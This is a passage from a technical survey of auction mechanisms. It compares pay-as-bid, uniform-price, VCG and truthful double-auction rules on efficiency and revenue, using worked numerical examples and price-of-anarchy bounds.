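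At a price of 4.50, buyer 5 could bid 4.60, push out one of the winning buyers and make a profit of 0.40. At 7.50, seller 7 could undercut a winning seller by asking 7.40. The excluded traders therefore keep the price within the Walrasian range.

The margin disappears in every equilibrium where traders have one unit each, use fixed bids and make at least one trade. A winning buyer lowers its bid to the lowest one that would still win, which is the higher of the best losing bid and the highest accepted ask. Winning sellers likewise raise their asks to the lower of the best losing ask and the lowest accepted bid. So all winning bids equal some number b, and all winning asks equal some number a. If b were above a, the best losing bid would be b and the best losing ask would be a. But the organiser would then have matched those two traders as well, so b and a must be equal.

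These equilibria are also efficient, because the buyers who trade are those with values above the common price and the sellers who trade are those with costs below it. Otherwise, an excluded buyer with a value above the price could profitably outbid a winning buyer, or an excluded seller with a cost below it could profitably undercut a winning seller.

### A market where nobody trades

Now suppose every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 11. To trade, a buyer would have to pay 11 for a unit worth at most 10 to it, and a seller would have to give its unit away. Nobody can gain by changing its bid alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but no trade takes place and the whole gain of 12 is lost. We therefore can't infer anything about welfare from a bound on the price, because the bound applies only to trades that take place.

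Uniform pricing has the same problem. In *Efficient Market Mechanisms for Network Resource Allocation*, Jain and Varaiya study a double auction in which buyers pay and sellers receive the highest accepted ask. They construct an efficient equilibrium in which only the seller with that ask misreports. In our market, seller 4 would ask 7 and everyone else would be honest. They also state that every equilibrium is efficient, but their proof omits the case where all the bids are too low and all the asks too high.

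The no-trade equilibrium is fragile. A seller that asks 11 can only sell to a buyer who is willing to lose money, so even a small chance of a serious bid gives the seller a reason to ask for less. A buyer that bids 0 likewise has a reason to bid more. But traders who expect an empty market may still stay away.

If traders randomise their bids, the organiser can again earn a margin. Suppose the only traders are a buyer who values the good at 10 and a seller whose cost is 2. The buyer bids 8 with probability 1/3 and 4 otherwise, while the seller asks 4 with probability 1/3 and 8 otherwise. Each then expects a profit of 2 from either price, and no other price does better. They fail to trade with probability 4/9, and the organiser keeps 4 with probability 1/9.

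### Which price bounds are proved?

The Walrasian range no longer reliably bounds equilibrium prices when traders have several units. Suppose the large buyer (with values of 10 and 8) and the large seller (with costs of 2 and 4) from the previous section are the only traders. Walrasian prices then lie between 4 and 8. But if the buyer bids 9 and 0 and the seller asks 9 and 11, they trade one unit at 9, and neither can do better by changing only their own bids or asks.

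Adding a small buyer with value 5 and a small seller with cost 7 brings the price back to between 5 and 7, but it doesn't guarantee the second trade. Suppose the large buyer bids 6 and 0, the large seller asks 6 and 11, and the two small traders report truthfully. One unit trades at 6, and each large trader makes 4. To get a second unit, the large buyer would have to bid 7 for both, which would still leave it with 18 − 14 = 4. To sell a second unit, the large seller would have to ask 5 for both, which would still leave it with 10 − 6 = 4. Neither gains from trading a second unit, so the market can stay at a total gain of 8 instead of 12.

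The worst-case bounds that Caragiannis and colleagues proved for procurement don't cover these markets, because the buyer in procurement doesn't bid. *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* also treats only the producers as strategic. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable bound for pay-as-bid markets with strategic multi-unit traders on both sides. The argument for single-unit traders covers only fixed bids and full information.

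Private information makes the multi-unit problem much harder. In *Multi-Unit Double Auctions*, Chandlekar, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) study one buyer and one seller who trade up to two units at the average of the last accepted bid and ask. Traders set their bids and asks by multiplying their values or costs by factors they choose. Even with these simplifications, they find that equilibrium analysis becomes intractable beyond two units, so they train a learning program to find good bids instead.

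### Bidding with private information

The case of one buyer and one seller with a single unit is still manageable. Let the value v and the cost c be private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under pay-as-bid, a buyer that bids b expects a profit of

(v − b) · (probability that the ask is at most b)

If the asks are spread evenly upwards from some lowest ask, the best bid is halfway between v and that ask. Similarly, the best ask is halfway between c and the highest bid. The lowest ask comes from a seller with no costs, so it is half the highest bid. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so it is halfway between 1 and the lowest ask. These two conditions give a lowest ask of 1/3 and a highest bid of 2/3. The equilibrium bids are therefore

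- buyer: v/2 + 1/6
- seller: c/2 + 1/3

Traders with no chance of trading can bid truthfully. Trade happens only if the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/3. A buyer with a value of 0.9 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 bid about 0.62 and 0.63, so they miss a trade worth 0.3.

The table compares this with two single-price rules. Under the midpoint rule, the price is halfway between the bid and the ask. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium for this rule with bids of 2v/3 + 1/12 and asks of 2c/3 + 1/4. Under the posted-price rule, the organiser offers a price of 1/2, and the two trade if both accept it.

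| Rule | When they trade | Share of possible gain achieved | Share that reaches the traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | v − c is at least 1/3 | 74% | 59% |
| Midpoint | v − c is at least 1/4 | 84% | 84% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | c ≤ 1/2 ≤ v | 75% | 75% |

In this equilibrium, pay-as-bid produces slightly smaller average gains from trade than a price set without using the bids, and the organiser keeps a fifth of the gains it does produce. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no subsidy-free rule can produce larger average gains than the midpoint rule in this case.

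### How quickly large markets become efficient

Bidders shade their bids less when they face more competition. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) shows that in an ordinary pay-as-bid sale of one object, with n bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, everyone bids (n − 1)/n of their value.

*Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* studies double auctions with a single market-clearing price, in which m buyers and m sellers trade one unit each. In a symmetric equilibrium, traders misreport by an amount of order 1/m, and the share of the total gains from trade that is lost is of order 1/m². Misreporting only affects traders whose values are within about 1/m of the market price. The average number of these traders stays roughly constant as m grows, and each missed trade is worth about 1/m, so the total loss is also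 about 1/m, while the total gains grow in proportion to m.

A price fixed in advance does much worse, with an inefficiency of order 1/√m. By chance, the numbers of willing buyers and sellers will differ by around √m, and the extra traders can't find a partner.

Cripps and Swinkels (2006), in *Efficiency of large double auctions*, show that inefficiency disappears almost as fast when traders may have several units and their values may be correlated or follow different distributions. With n traders, the rate is 1/n^(2−α) for any α > 0. The theorem applies only to "nontrivial" equilibria, because a market where nobody bids seriously stays inefficient however large it is.

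The known results for pay-as-bid are weaker. Swinkels (2001), in *Efficiency of Large Private Value Auctions*, shows that pay-as-bid and uniform-price auctions of many units come arbitrarily close to efficiency as they grow, even if total demand and supply are uncertain, but only one side bids strategically in these auctions. Pay-as-bid double auctions probably behave similarly, because traders who can predict the market price will all bid close to it, but this argument is not a proof and gives no rate of convergence.

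### Giving up the least valuable trade

An organiser who doesn't want to depend on how traders shade their bids can use a truthful rule. To avoid a subsidy, such a rule has to give up some trades. *A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) presents a rule for single-unit traders that gives up at most one trade.

Let k be the number of efficient trades. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, describe McAfee's steps as follows:

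1. Take the average of the best excluded bid and the best excluded ask.
2. If all k efficient pairs would accept this price, they trade at it.
3. Otherwise, cancel the least valuable of the k trades. The remaining buyers pay the bid of the buyer who was dropped, and the remaining sellers receive the ask of the seller who was dropped.

In our market, the excluded traders' average is (5 + 7)/2 = 6. Both pairs accept this price, so no gain is lost. If seller 7's cost were 12 instead, the average would be 8.50, which buyer 8 wouldn't pay, so the organiser would cancel the trade between buyer 8 and seller 4. Buyer 10 would pay 8, seller 2 would receive 4, and the organiser would keep 4. The total gain would fall from 12 to 8, although both trades could have taken place at a price of 6.

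The rule is truthful because a trader who trades never sets its own price. The cancelled trade is the least valuable of the k, so the remaining trades achieve at least 1 − 1/k of the possible gain. But that gain includes the organiser's money, and Segal-Halevi and colleagues give an example in which the organiser takes nearly all of it. Nine buyers value the good at 100 and nine sellers have no costs, while a tenth buyer values it at 99 and a tenth seller has a cost of 1. The organiser cancels the tenth trade, charges each remaining buyer 99 and pays each remaining seller 1. The nine trades create a gain of 900, of which the traders get only 18.

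This extreme is unusual when there are many traders. By our calculation, with n buyers, n sellers, and buyers' values and sellers' costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the organiser cancels a trade about half the time when n is large. The average loss of efficiency is about 1/(2n), out of a gain of about n/4. The organiser keeps 1/4 on average, exactly what it would lose under VCG. With 100 traders on each side, the average loss of efficiency is 0.005 out of a gain of 24.9.

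If the organiser always cancelled the last trade, even when step 2 would keep it, it would earn about 3/4 on average. It could then break even on average by running VCG with probability 3/4 and cancelling the last trade otherwise. The random choice doesn't affect truthfulness, but the organiser has to know how values are distributed to set these probabilities.

Segal-Halevi and colleagues' rule leaves all the money with the traders. Its single price is the lower of the best excluded ask and the kth-highest bid. If the excluded ask is lower, all k pairs trade. Otherwise, the kth buyer drops out, and a lottery excludes one of the k sellers. When seller 7's cost is 12, the price is 8, and buyer 10 buys from seller 2 or seller 4 with equal chances. The average gain is 7, and the traders keep all of it. Under McAfee's rule, the gain is 8, but the traders keep only 4. The lottery is necessary because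 if the lowest ask always won, seller 4 could ask for 1, win the trade and receive 8.

Adding one more buyer can also make up for the lost trade. Babaioff, Goldner and Gonczarowski (2019), in *Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Welfare Maximization in Two-Sided Markets*, replace McAfee's average with the best excluded bid. If all values and costs come from the same distribution, this rule with one extra buyer produces an average gain from trade at least as large as full efficiency in the original market. For one seller and one buyer, with cost and value spread evenly between 0 and 1, full efficiency produces an average gain of 1/6. With a second buyer, the seller trades when both buyers' values exceed its cost. This happens a third of the time, and the average gain when it does is 1/2, so the overall average is also 1/6.

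If buyers' and sellers' values have different distributions, one extra buyer may not be enough. Babaioff and colleagues show that with one seller and one buyer, four extra buyers are enough if a buyer's value is at least as likely as the seller's to exceed any given amount. Without such a condition, no fixed number is enough.

### Truthful rules for larger traders

McAfee's rule is no longer truthful if traders can trade several units. Suppose one buyer has values of 10 and 8 for two units, and the excluded seller's cost is still 12. The organiser cancels the second trade and charges the buyer 8 for the first unit. That price is the buyer's own bid for the second unit, so the buyer can lower that bid to 6 and pay only 6 for the first.

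One solution is to take each trader's price from a different group of traders. The rule known as MUDA (for "multi-unit double auction") works in four steps:

1. Divide the traders into two halves at random.
2. Calculate a market-clearing price for each half from its bids.
3. Offer each half the price from the *other* half, and let each trader choose how much to buy or sell.
4. If one side wants to trade more than the other, ration it. The organiser can serve the traders on that side in random order, or hold a Vickrey auction among them with the offered price as the reserve.

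No trader can influence the price it is offered, so traders have no reason to bid dishonestly, provided that each extra unit is worth no more to a buyer than the one before and costs a seller no less. With random rationing, all trades within each half take place at one price, so the organiser neither gains nor loses money.

Suppose buyers 10 and 5 and seller 4 of the original market are in one half, and buyer 8 and sellers 2 and 7 are in the other. The midpoints of their Walrasian price ranges are 7.50 and 4.50, and each half trades at the other's midpoint. At 4.50, both buyers in the first half want the only unit. At 7.50, both sellers in the second half want to serve the only buyer. With random rationing, each half gains either 6 or 1, so the average total gain is 7 out of a possible 12. Vickrey auctions would instead select buyer 10 and seller 2 and achieve the full 12. If all three buyers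 had been in one half and all three sellers in the other, nobody could have traded.

The share of the gain achieved approaches 100% as the market grows, provided no trader is too large a part of it, but convergence is slow. For single-unit traders, Segal-Halevi and colleagues put the loss from this kind of random splitting on the order of √(ln k / k), where k is the number of efficient trades, compared with 1/k for McAfee's rule. With 10,000 efficient trades, and ignoring constant factors, the losses are about 3% and 0.01%.

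*A dominant strategy double clock auction with estimation-based tâtonnement* (Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2021) describes a two-phase auction that keeps all traders in one market and estimates the price from those who have already left.

In the first phase, one clock shows buyers a rising price, and another shows sellers a falling one. Traders say how many units they want to trade at the current price, and may only reduce that number. When a trader's number reaches zero, the trader leaves permanently, and the auctioneer uses the trader's past answers to update an estimate of total demand and supply. The buyers' clock moves if estimated demand exceeds estimated supply, the sellers' clock moves if supply exceeds demand, and both move if the two are equal. The phase ends when the clocks meet at a reserve price r.

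In the second phase, the auctioneer compares actual demand and supply at r. The side with the smaller total trades its full quantity at r. The other side competes to trade those units in a clock version of the Vickrey auction, starting from r. Buyers therefore pay at least r and sellers receive at most r, so the auctioneer never runs a deficit. Answering honestly is a dominant strategy, because r depends only on traders who have dropped out, and staying in longer to influence it would mean trading at a loss.

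The loss comes from errors in r. In the earlier market with the large buyer, the large seller, buyer 5 and seller 7, both efficient trades happen if the clocks meet at 6. If they meet at 8.50, the large buyer wants only one unit, and the sellers compete for that sale until seller 7 drops out at a price of 7. The large seller receives 7, the large buyer pays 8.50, and the organiser keeps 1.50. The second trade, worth 4, doesn't happen. The trades that happen are always the most valuable ones for that quantity, which MUDA can't guarantee.

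Loertscher and Mezzetti prove that the expected percentage loss shrinks at rate 1/n as the market grows, if traders' values aren't too strongly correlated and the traders who drop out reveal enough about those who remain. The second condition fails if, for example, every buyer has the highest possible value for its first unit and every seller has the lowest possible cost, because nobody drops out. In their simulations, the clock auction does better than random splitting when there are few traders with few units each. With two buyers and two sellers who have one unit each and evenly spread values, random splitting gains at most 1/3 on average, and making only the single best trade gains 11/30.

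### One buyer, one seller and a posted price

With one buyer and one seller, there are no other traders' bids from which to set a price. If the organiser wants a truthful rule that balances the budget exactly and never makes anyone worse off, it can essentially only post a price, possibly a random one, that doesn't depend on the bids.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that if the organiser knows the distributions of the buyer's and the seller's values, and the two values are independent, the best posted price always achieves at least 0.738024 of the highest possible expected welfare. No larger fraction is guaranteed for every pair of distributions. Earlier researchers had shown that this limit lies between 0.7292 and 0.73805.

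Suppose the buyer's value is 1 with a probability of 99% and 100 otherwise, while the seller values the object at 0 or 2 with equal probability. At a price of 1, both types of buyer accept, but the seller refuses if it values the object at 2. At a price of 2, the seller always accepts, but the buyer almost never does. Each price achieves about 80% of the possible welfare, and no other price does better. The worst cases that Lin and colleagues find have a similar structure, in which the buyer's value is usually ordinary but has a tiny chance of being enormous.

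Welfare here includes what the object is worth to the seller if no trade happens, which makes the guarantee look better than it would as a share of the gain from trade. In the earlier example with evenly spread values, a posted price of 1/2 achieves 94% of the possible welfare but only 75% of the possible gain. There is no guaranteed share of the gain that holds in every market. Lin and colleagues calculate how the guarantee shrinks as the possible gain becomes small compared with the seller's initial value:

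| Possible gain ÷ seller's initial value | Guaranteed share of the gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 1/10 | 36% |
| 1/100 | 26% |

A weaker kind of truthfulness allows a slightly better guarantee. Dobzinski (2026), in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, shows that a suitable reserve price always secures 0.746 of the possible welfare. Lin and colleagues explain that under this mechanism honesty is a dominant strategy for the seller but is best for the buyer only on average.

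The problem is harder when the seller owns two units. Lin and colleagues construct a two-unit market in which both traders value a second unit less than the first, and no single posted price achieves more than 0.7290804 of the possible welfare. They conjecture that the exact guarantee for two units is about 0.72908, but they haven't proved that a posted price can achieve it in every such market.

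## How do the rules compare on efficiency and revenue when values are private?

Most research on bidding with private information studies auctions in which a seller offers identical units to several buyers. The results carry over to procurement if we measure costs and asking prices down from the price cap M. A plant with unit cost c that asks for b earns b − c per unit, the same as a buyer who values a unit at M − c and bids M − b. The two auctions therefore have the same equilibria. High revenue in the sale corresponds to a low bill in procurement, and zero revenue corresponds to procurement at the price cap.

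Percentage guarantees on efficiency carry over less well from the sale to procurement. The total value created in the sale corresponds to M times demand, minus production cost, where M is the cap. Suppose demand is 1, the cap is 800 and the lowest possible production cost is 10, so the best possible value is 790. A theorem that guarantees 63% of this value guarantees about 499. In procurement, this only means that production costs at most about 301, or thirty times the minimum.

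In the auctions below, the uniform price is the highest *rejected* bid, as in most of this literature. Unless stated otherwise, bidders bid truthfully under VCG, so the units always go to the bidders who value them most.

### Unequal shading

Pay-as-bid and uniform pricing misallocate units when bidders shade some bids more than others. Lowering every bid by the same amount would not change who wins.

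*Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two bidders and two units. A bidder's private value v is the same for both units and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100.

Under uniform pricing, there is an equilibrium in which each bidder bids v for the first unit and nothing for the second. Suppose a bidder raises its second bid slightly above b. For each extra unit of money it bids, it gains (v − b)/100 on average from winning the second unit more often. But it loses (100 − b)/100 on average, because its second bid sets the price when it wins only one unit. The net effect is (v − 100)/100, which is negative for any v below 100. This kind of shading is called *demand reduction*. In procurement, a power company does the same when it holds back its second plant to raise the price paid to its first.

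Each bidder gets one unit for free in this equilibrium, even if one values both units far more than the other does. Under pay-as-bid, each bidder bids half their value, v/2, for each unit, so both units go to the bidder with the higher value.

Pay-as-bid loses this advantage when bidders value a second unit less than the first. If the second is worth half as much, for example, a bidder with values of 80 and 40 bids 29.5 and 23.2, while a rival with values of 50 and 25 bids 21.5 and 13.1. The first bidder wins both units, even though the second is worth only 40 to it and would be worth 50 to the rival.

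This happens because a bidder's second unit competes only against the rival's first unit. Second-unit values lie between 0 and 50 and first-unit values between 0 and 100, so each contest is a first-price auction between a weak bidder and a strong one. In the equilibrium Roughgarden and colleagues give for such an auction, the weak bidder bids closer to its value because it faces stiffer competition.

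The table gives averages for both versions of the example. We calculated the figures for the second version from the equilibrium bids.

| Rule | Total value, equal units | Revenue, equal units | Total value, second unit worth half | Revenue, second unit worth half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 133.3 | 66.7 | 108.3 | 41.7 |
| Pay-as-bid | 133.3 | 66.7 | 106.3 | 45.9 |
| Uniform price | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

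In procurement terms, the first version has two plants that can each supply two units, at costs between 0 and 100, and a buyer who needs two units. With demand reduction, the buyer pays the cap of 100 for each unit, or 200 in total. Under the other two rules, it pays an average of 133.3 in total.

### When uniform pricing can be efficient

Uniform pricing also has an efficient equilibrium in the first version, in which both bidders bid v for both units. The winner takes both units at a price set by the loser's bid. Neither bidder's own bid affects what they pay, so neither has a reason to bid below v.

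Ausubel and colleagues assume that each bidder values every unit equally up to some capacity. They show that when values are independent and drawn from the same distribution, uniform pricing has an efficient equilibrium only if all bidders have the same capacity and supply is an exact multiple of it.

Suppose three units are for sale and three bidders each want two, valuing both equally. Efficiency requires that the bidder with the highest value win two units and the next-highest win one. Each bidder must also bid the same for both units, because otherwise someone who values the good less could win one. But under uniform pricing, the second-highest bidder's losing bid would set the price of the unit that bidder wins, which gives the bidder a reason to lower it. Pay-as-bid has an efficient equilibrium in this market, because lowering the bid for one unit doesn't make the other cheaper. It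 generally loses this efficiency if the bidders' capacities or value distributions differ.

### A bound from one deviation

Calculating equilibria is usually impossible when many different bidders want several units each. We can still bound the efficiency loss by asking what each bidder could have earned from one particular alternative bid, a method called a *smoothness argument*.

In a pay-as-bid auction where each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last, suppose the efficient allocation would give a bidder x units, worth V in total to that bidder. The bidder could bid half its average value per unit, h = V/(2x), for each of x units. Suppose it then wins m of them.

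- The m units are worth at least 2h each on average, so its profit is at least m · h.
- It fails to win the other x − m units only because the bids it would have to displace are at least h each.

In equilibrium, the bidder earns at least as much as it could from this deviation, so its profit plus the x lowest winning bids is at least x · h, which is V/2.

Now add up this inequality for all the bidders. The efficient shares add up to the number of units for sale, so the winning bids in the sum come to at most the auctioneer's revenue:

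total profit + revenue ≥ ½ · (best possible total value)

The left-hand side is the total value that the auction actually creates. Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least half of what is possible.

When values are private, a bidder doesn't know its efficient share x. It can instead draw values for imaginary rivals from the known distribution and use its efficient share against them. The argument then holds on average if the bidders' values are independent.

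A random bid gives a better bound. Suppose the bidder bids its average value times a random number t, drawn from between 0 and 1 − 1/e with probability density 1/(1 − t). A unit won at t earns a profit of 1 − t times the average value, and the density cancels the factor 1 − t. The expected profit on a unit therefore falls by as much as the rival bid rises, and the ½ in the inequality becomes 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

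*On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions* (de Keijzer, Markakis and colleagues, 2013) proves this bound, stated as a *price of anarchy* of at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best possible total value to the total value in the worst equilibrium.

The last step fails under uniform pricing because the winning bids can be much higher than the revenue. De Keijzer and colleagues therefore assume that no bidder's total bid for any number of units exceeds their value for those units. The winning bids then add up to at most the total value created. But that value is counted twice in the proof, once to cover the profits and once to cover the bids, so the price of anarchy is at most 3.15.

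Without this assumption, there is no bound at all, because uniform pricing has the same kind of overbidding equilibria as VCG.

### How tight are the bounds?

| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best total value | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 100% | truthful bids |
| Pay-as-bid | 63% | each extra unit worth no more than the last |
| Pay-as-bid | 50% | units may be worth more together, within limits |
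| Uniform price | 32% | each extra unit worth no more than the last, no overbidding |
| Uniform price | 25% | units may be worth more together, within limits, no overbidding |

The "limits" in the table require that a package is never worth more to a bidder than the sum of any two parts it can be split into. The third unit can still add more value than the second, for example when one unit is worth 1, two are worth 1 in total and three are worth 2 in total.

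Typical losses under pay-as-bid may be much smaller than 37%. De Keijzer and colleagues show that every equilibrium in fixed bids is efficient, so all the loss comes from private information or random bidding. They also show that this kind of proof cannot guarantee more than 63% of the possible value, but not that any auction loses the other 37%. In *Towards a Characterization of Worst Case Equilibria in the Discriminatory Price Auction*, Markakis, Sgouritsa and Tsikiridis study bidders who know one another's values and value each unit equally up to a limit. With two bidders, the price of anarchy is exactly 1.1095, so the auction achieves at least 90% of the possible value. The worst-case loss is larger with more bidders or private information.

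Jin and Lu (2022) show in *First Price Auction is $1-1/e^2$ Efficient* that a first-price auction for a single object with private values always achieves at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, of the best possible value. No higher guarantee is possible.

Uniform pricing can do much worse. In an example from de Keijzer and colleagues with ten units, bidder 1 values its first unit at 10 and any more at nothing, while bidder 2 values every unit at 1. If bidder 1 bids 1 for each unit and bidder 2 bids 0, bidder 1 wins all ten for free. Bidder 2 has no reason to change its bid, because it would have to pay 1 for a unit worth 1 to it. The total value is 10, but it would be 19 if bidder 2 got nine of the units. Bidder 1's bids add up to no more than the ten units are worth to it, but it bids 1 for each of nine units that add nothing to that value.

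Bidding more for an extra unit than the value it adds is a weakly dominated strategy, and ruling it out improves the efficiency guarantee. *On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (2012) shows that uniform pricing is then at least 63% efficient in every equilibrium with fixed bids.

Many real auctions let each bidder name only one price and a maximum quantity. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) shows that the exact price of anarchy of uniform pricing in these auctions is 2.188, so the auction achieves at least 46% of the possible value. This result assumes that bidders' values are fixed and that, on average, no bidder bids more than its units are worth. It also holds when bidders use learning algorithms that cause their bids to become correlated.

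### When the rules raise the same revenue

As an earlier section explained, a trader's expected profit must rise with its value at a rate equal to its chance of trading. If a bidder values all its units equally, this rate is the number of units it expects to win. The payment rule doesn't appear in this calculation. It follows that two auctions raise the same revenue on average if they give each bidder the same expected quantity at every value and a bidder with a value of zero pays nothing. *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (Hartline, Hoy and Taggart, 2019) states this result, known as *revenue equivalence*.

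Pay-as-bid, uniform pricing and VCG all have equilibria that give the units to the bidders with the highest values when each bidder wants one unit and all values come from the same distribution. In these equilibria the three rules raise the same amount, which is why pay-as-bid and VCG both raise 66.7 in the first version of the two-unit example.

With multi-unit demand, bidders usually shade their bids unequally, so a bidder no longer wins the same quantity under both rules. An inefficient allocation can raise more revenue than an efficient one. In the second version of the example, pay-as-bid creates 2 less in value than VCG but raises 4.2 more in revenue, because bidders earn less profit.

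### Rankings that go both ways

Ausubel and colleagues conclude that neither pay-as-bid nor uniform pricing is always better on efficiency or revenue. In one of their examples, two bidders each want two units, and each bidder values both units the same. Bidder 1's value per unit lies between 0 and 66.7, and bidder 2's lies between 0 and 133.3. Pay-as-bid raises 61.2 on average, while VCG and the efficient equilibrium of uniform pricing raise 55.6. Pay-as-bid is slightly less efficient, with an average total value of 141.7 compared with 144.4 under the other two.

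Another example is meant to show the opposite revenue ranking, but its total value under pay-as-bid is too low to be correct. Bidder 1's value lies between 0 and 80 and bidder 2's between 40 and 80. According to the paper, total value is 95.2 and revenue 62.0 under pay-as-bid, compared with 126.7 and 73.3 under VCG. Pay-as-bid would then achieve only 75% of the possible value. The auction works like two identical first-price auctions for single objects, and Jin and Lu's theorem rules out efficiency that low in such auctions.

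We solved the equilibrium again and found that pay-as-bid creates about 125.2 in total value and raises about 80.4 in revenue, more revenue than under VCG. The paper's argument leaves out bidder 2's expected profit when its value is the lowest possible, 40. This profit is 10 per unit under VCG but 5 under pay-as-bid.

It is still true that either rule can raise more revenue. Suppose both bidders' values lie between 0 and 100, but bidder 1 has no use for the good half the time. By our calculation, VCG raises 33.3 and pay-as-bid only about 30.0. Bidder 2 often faces no competition, so under pay-as-bid it never bids more than 33.3, even if it values the good at 100. Under VCG, it pays bidder 1's full value whenever bidder 1 wants the good and loses. VCG is also slightly more efficient here, with a total value of 116.7, compared with 115.0 under pay-as-bid.

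### When bidders are alike

The revenue ranking is clearer when bidders know they all have the same values but don't know how much the auctioneer will sell. Ausubel and colleagues assume that the value of an extra unit falls steadily with the quantity a bidder already has. They prove that, for a broad family of supply distributions, pay-as-bid raises the most revenue on average in the equilibria with straight-line bid schedules, followed by VCG and then uniform pricing.

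Suppose there are three bidders, and a bidder who already has q units values a little more at 100 − q per unit. Each bidder's share of the supply is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 units. Their formulas give these bids and average payments:

| Rule | Bid for the qth unit | Average payment per bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid | 82 − 0.4q | 1,170 |
| VCG | 100 − q | 1,125 |
| Uniform price | 100 − 2q | 900 |

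The units are worth 1,350 on average to each bidder. All three rules divide the supply equally, so all are efficient, but they raise different amounts of revenue. Revenue equivalence doesn't apply because it compares a bidder's profits at different private values, and these bidders have no private values.

With many bidders and the same supply per bidder, all three rules raise about 1,200 on average. But Ausubel and colleagues find that a risk-averse seller would then prefer uniform pricing, because revenue varies more under pay-as-bid.

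A seller using pay-as-bid can raise more revenue by removing the uncertainty about supply. If it announces that it will sell exactly 15 units per bidder, there is an equilibrium in which everyone bids 85, the value of the 15th unit, and pays 1,275. Uniform pricing can't raise more than this unless someone bids above value, because at least one bidder must receive 15 units or more, and its bid for the last of them is at most 85, so the uniform price can't exceed 85.

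Marek Pycia and Kyle Woodward extend this argument in *A Case for Pay-as-Bid Auctions*. They show that pay-as-bid has a unique equilibrium when bidders share the same information, and that a seller who sets supply and the reserve price optimally earns at least as much as under uniform pricing. Uniform pricing may raise as much revenue in its best equilibrium for the seller, but it can have other equilibria that raise much less.

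This argument may rely on implausible bids. In our example, each bidder must also bid 85 for units beyond its 15th, which are worth less than that to it. Otherwise its rivals could lower their own bids and lose only a few units. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) point out in *Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions under Limited Information* that pay-as-bid equilibria can involve such dominated bids.

### Bidding without knowing the rivals

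Kasberger and Woodward also drop the assumption that bidders know how their rivals will bid. Their approach suits new markets and markets that have just had a shock, where bidders haven't had time to learn. Each bidder chooses the bids that minimise its largest possible *loss*, the extra profit it could have expected if it had known the distribution of rival bids.

Suppose a bidder values each of two units at 1 and bids b₁ and b₂ under pay-as-bid. Its largest loss depends on how many units it wins:

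- If it wins none, it could have bought both for just over b₁, so it loses up to 2 − 2b₁.
- If it wins one, it could have bought both for just over b₂ each, so it loses up to 1 + b₁ − 2b₂.
- If it wins both, it might have got them for almost nothing, so it loses up to b₁ + b₂.

These losses are equal if the bids are 5/9 and 1/3, and any other bids make at least one loss larger. Under uniform pricing, a similar calculation gives bids of 1 and 1/2. The bidder no longer bids zero for its second unit, because it might then miss a very cheap unit.

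The next table shows the seller's revenue when one of two bidders values each unit at 100. The last column uses the lowest accepted bid as the uniform price, so a bidder's first and second bids are 2/3 and 1/3 of the bidder's value.

| Other bidder's value | Pay-as-bid | Uniform, highest rejected bid | Uniform, lowest accepted bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88.9 | 60 | 66.7 |
| 55 | 88.9 | 100 | 73.3 |
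| 90 | 105.6 | 100 | 120 |

Each rule raises the most revenue in one of the rows. Pay-as-bid raises the most when the bidders' values are far apart, because the winner's payment doesn't depend on how weak its rival is. Kasberger and Woodward prove that pay-as-bid is at least as efficient as either version of uniform pricing in two-unit auctions like this one.

If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, we calculate that pay-as-bid raises 62.2 on average with these bids, slightly less than its equilibrium revenue of 66.7. Uniform pricing with the highest rejected bid raises 50, compared with zero in the demand-reduction equilibrium. Most of the revenue difference between the two rules in that equilibrium therefore depends on bidders knowing enough about their rivals to bid zero safely.

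### Revenue compared with the best possible auction

None of these auctions is designed to maximise revenue. To find the most a seller could earn, Hartline and colleagues use the *virtual value* from Roger Myerson's 1981 theory of optimal auctions:

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

Here F(v) is the chance that the bidder's value is below v, and f is the probability density. The second term reflects the profit the seller must leave to bidders with higher values, who could otherwise pretend to have value v. If bidders with the lowest possible value earn nothing, expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winners.

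If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the virtual value is 2v − 100, which is negative below 50, so the seller should set a reserve price of 50. In the first version of the two-unit example, this raises revenue under both pay-as-bid and VCG from 66.7 to 83.3, the highest possible, but leaves both units unsold a quarter of the time.

When bidders differ, calculating the auction that maximises revenue requires more information, and that auction may sometimes favour a weaker bidder over a stronger one. Hartline and colleagues study a simpler method, a first-price auction for one object in which the seller sets each bidder's reserve at the price it would charge if that bidder were alone. They show that if virtual values rise with real values, every equilibrium raises at least 32% of the maximum revenue. The guarantee also covers some auctions of several objects, but only if a single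 number describes how much each bidder values winning. They note that VCG with similar reserves also guarantees a constant fraction of the maximum.

### When money isn't linear

All the results so far assume that a bidder's profit is the value of its units minus its payment. Under this assumption, spending 10 on one unit doesn't affect how much the bidder is willing to pay for the next. VCG's truthfulness depends on this assumption, because it lets the bidder treat each unit as a separate purchase.

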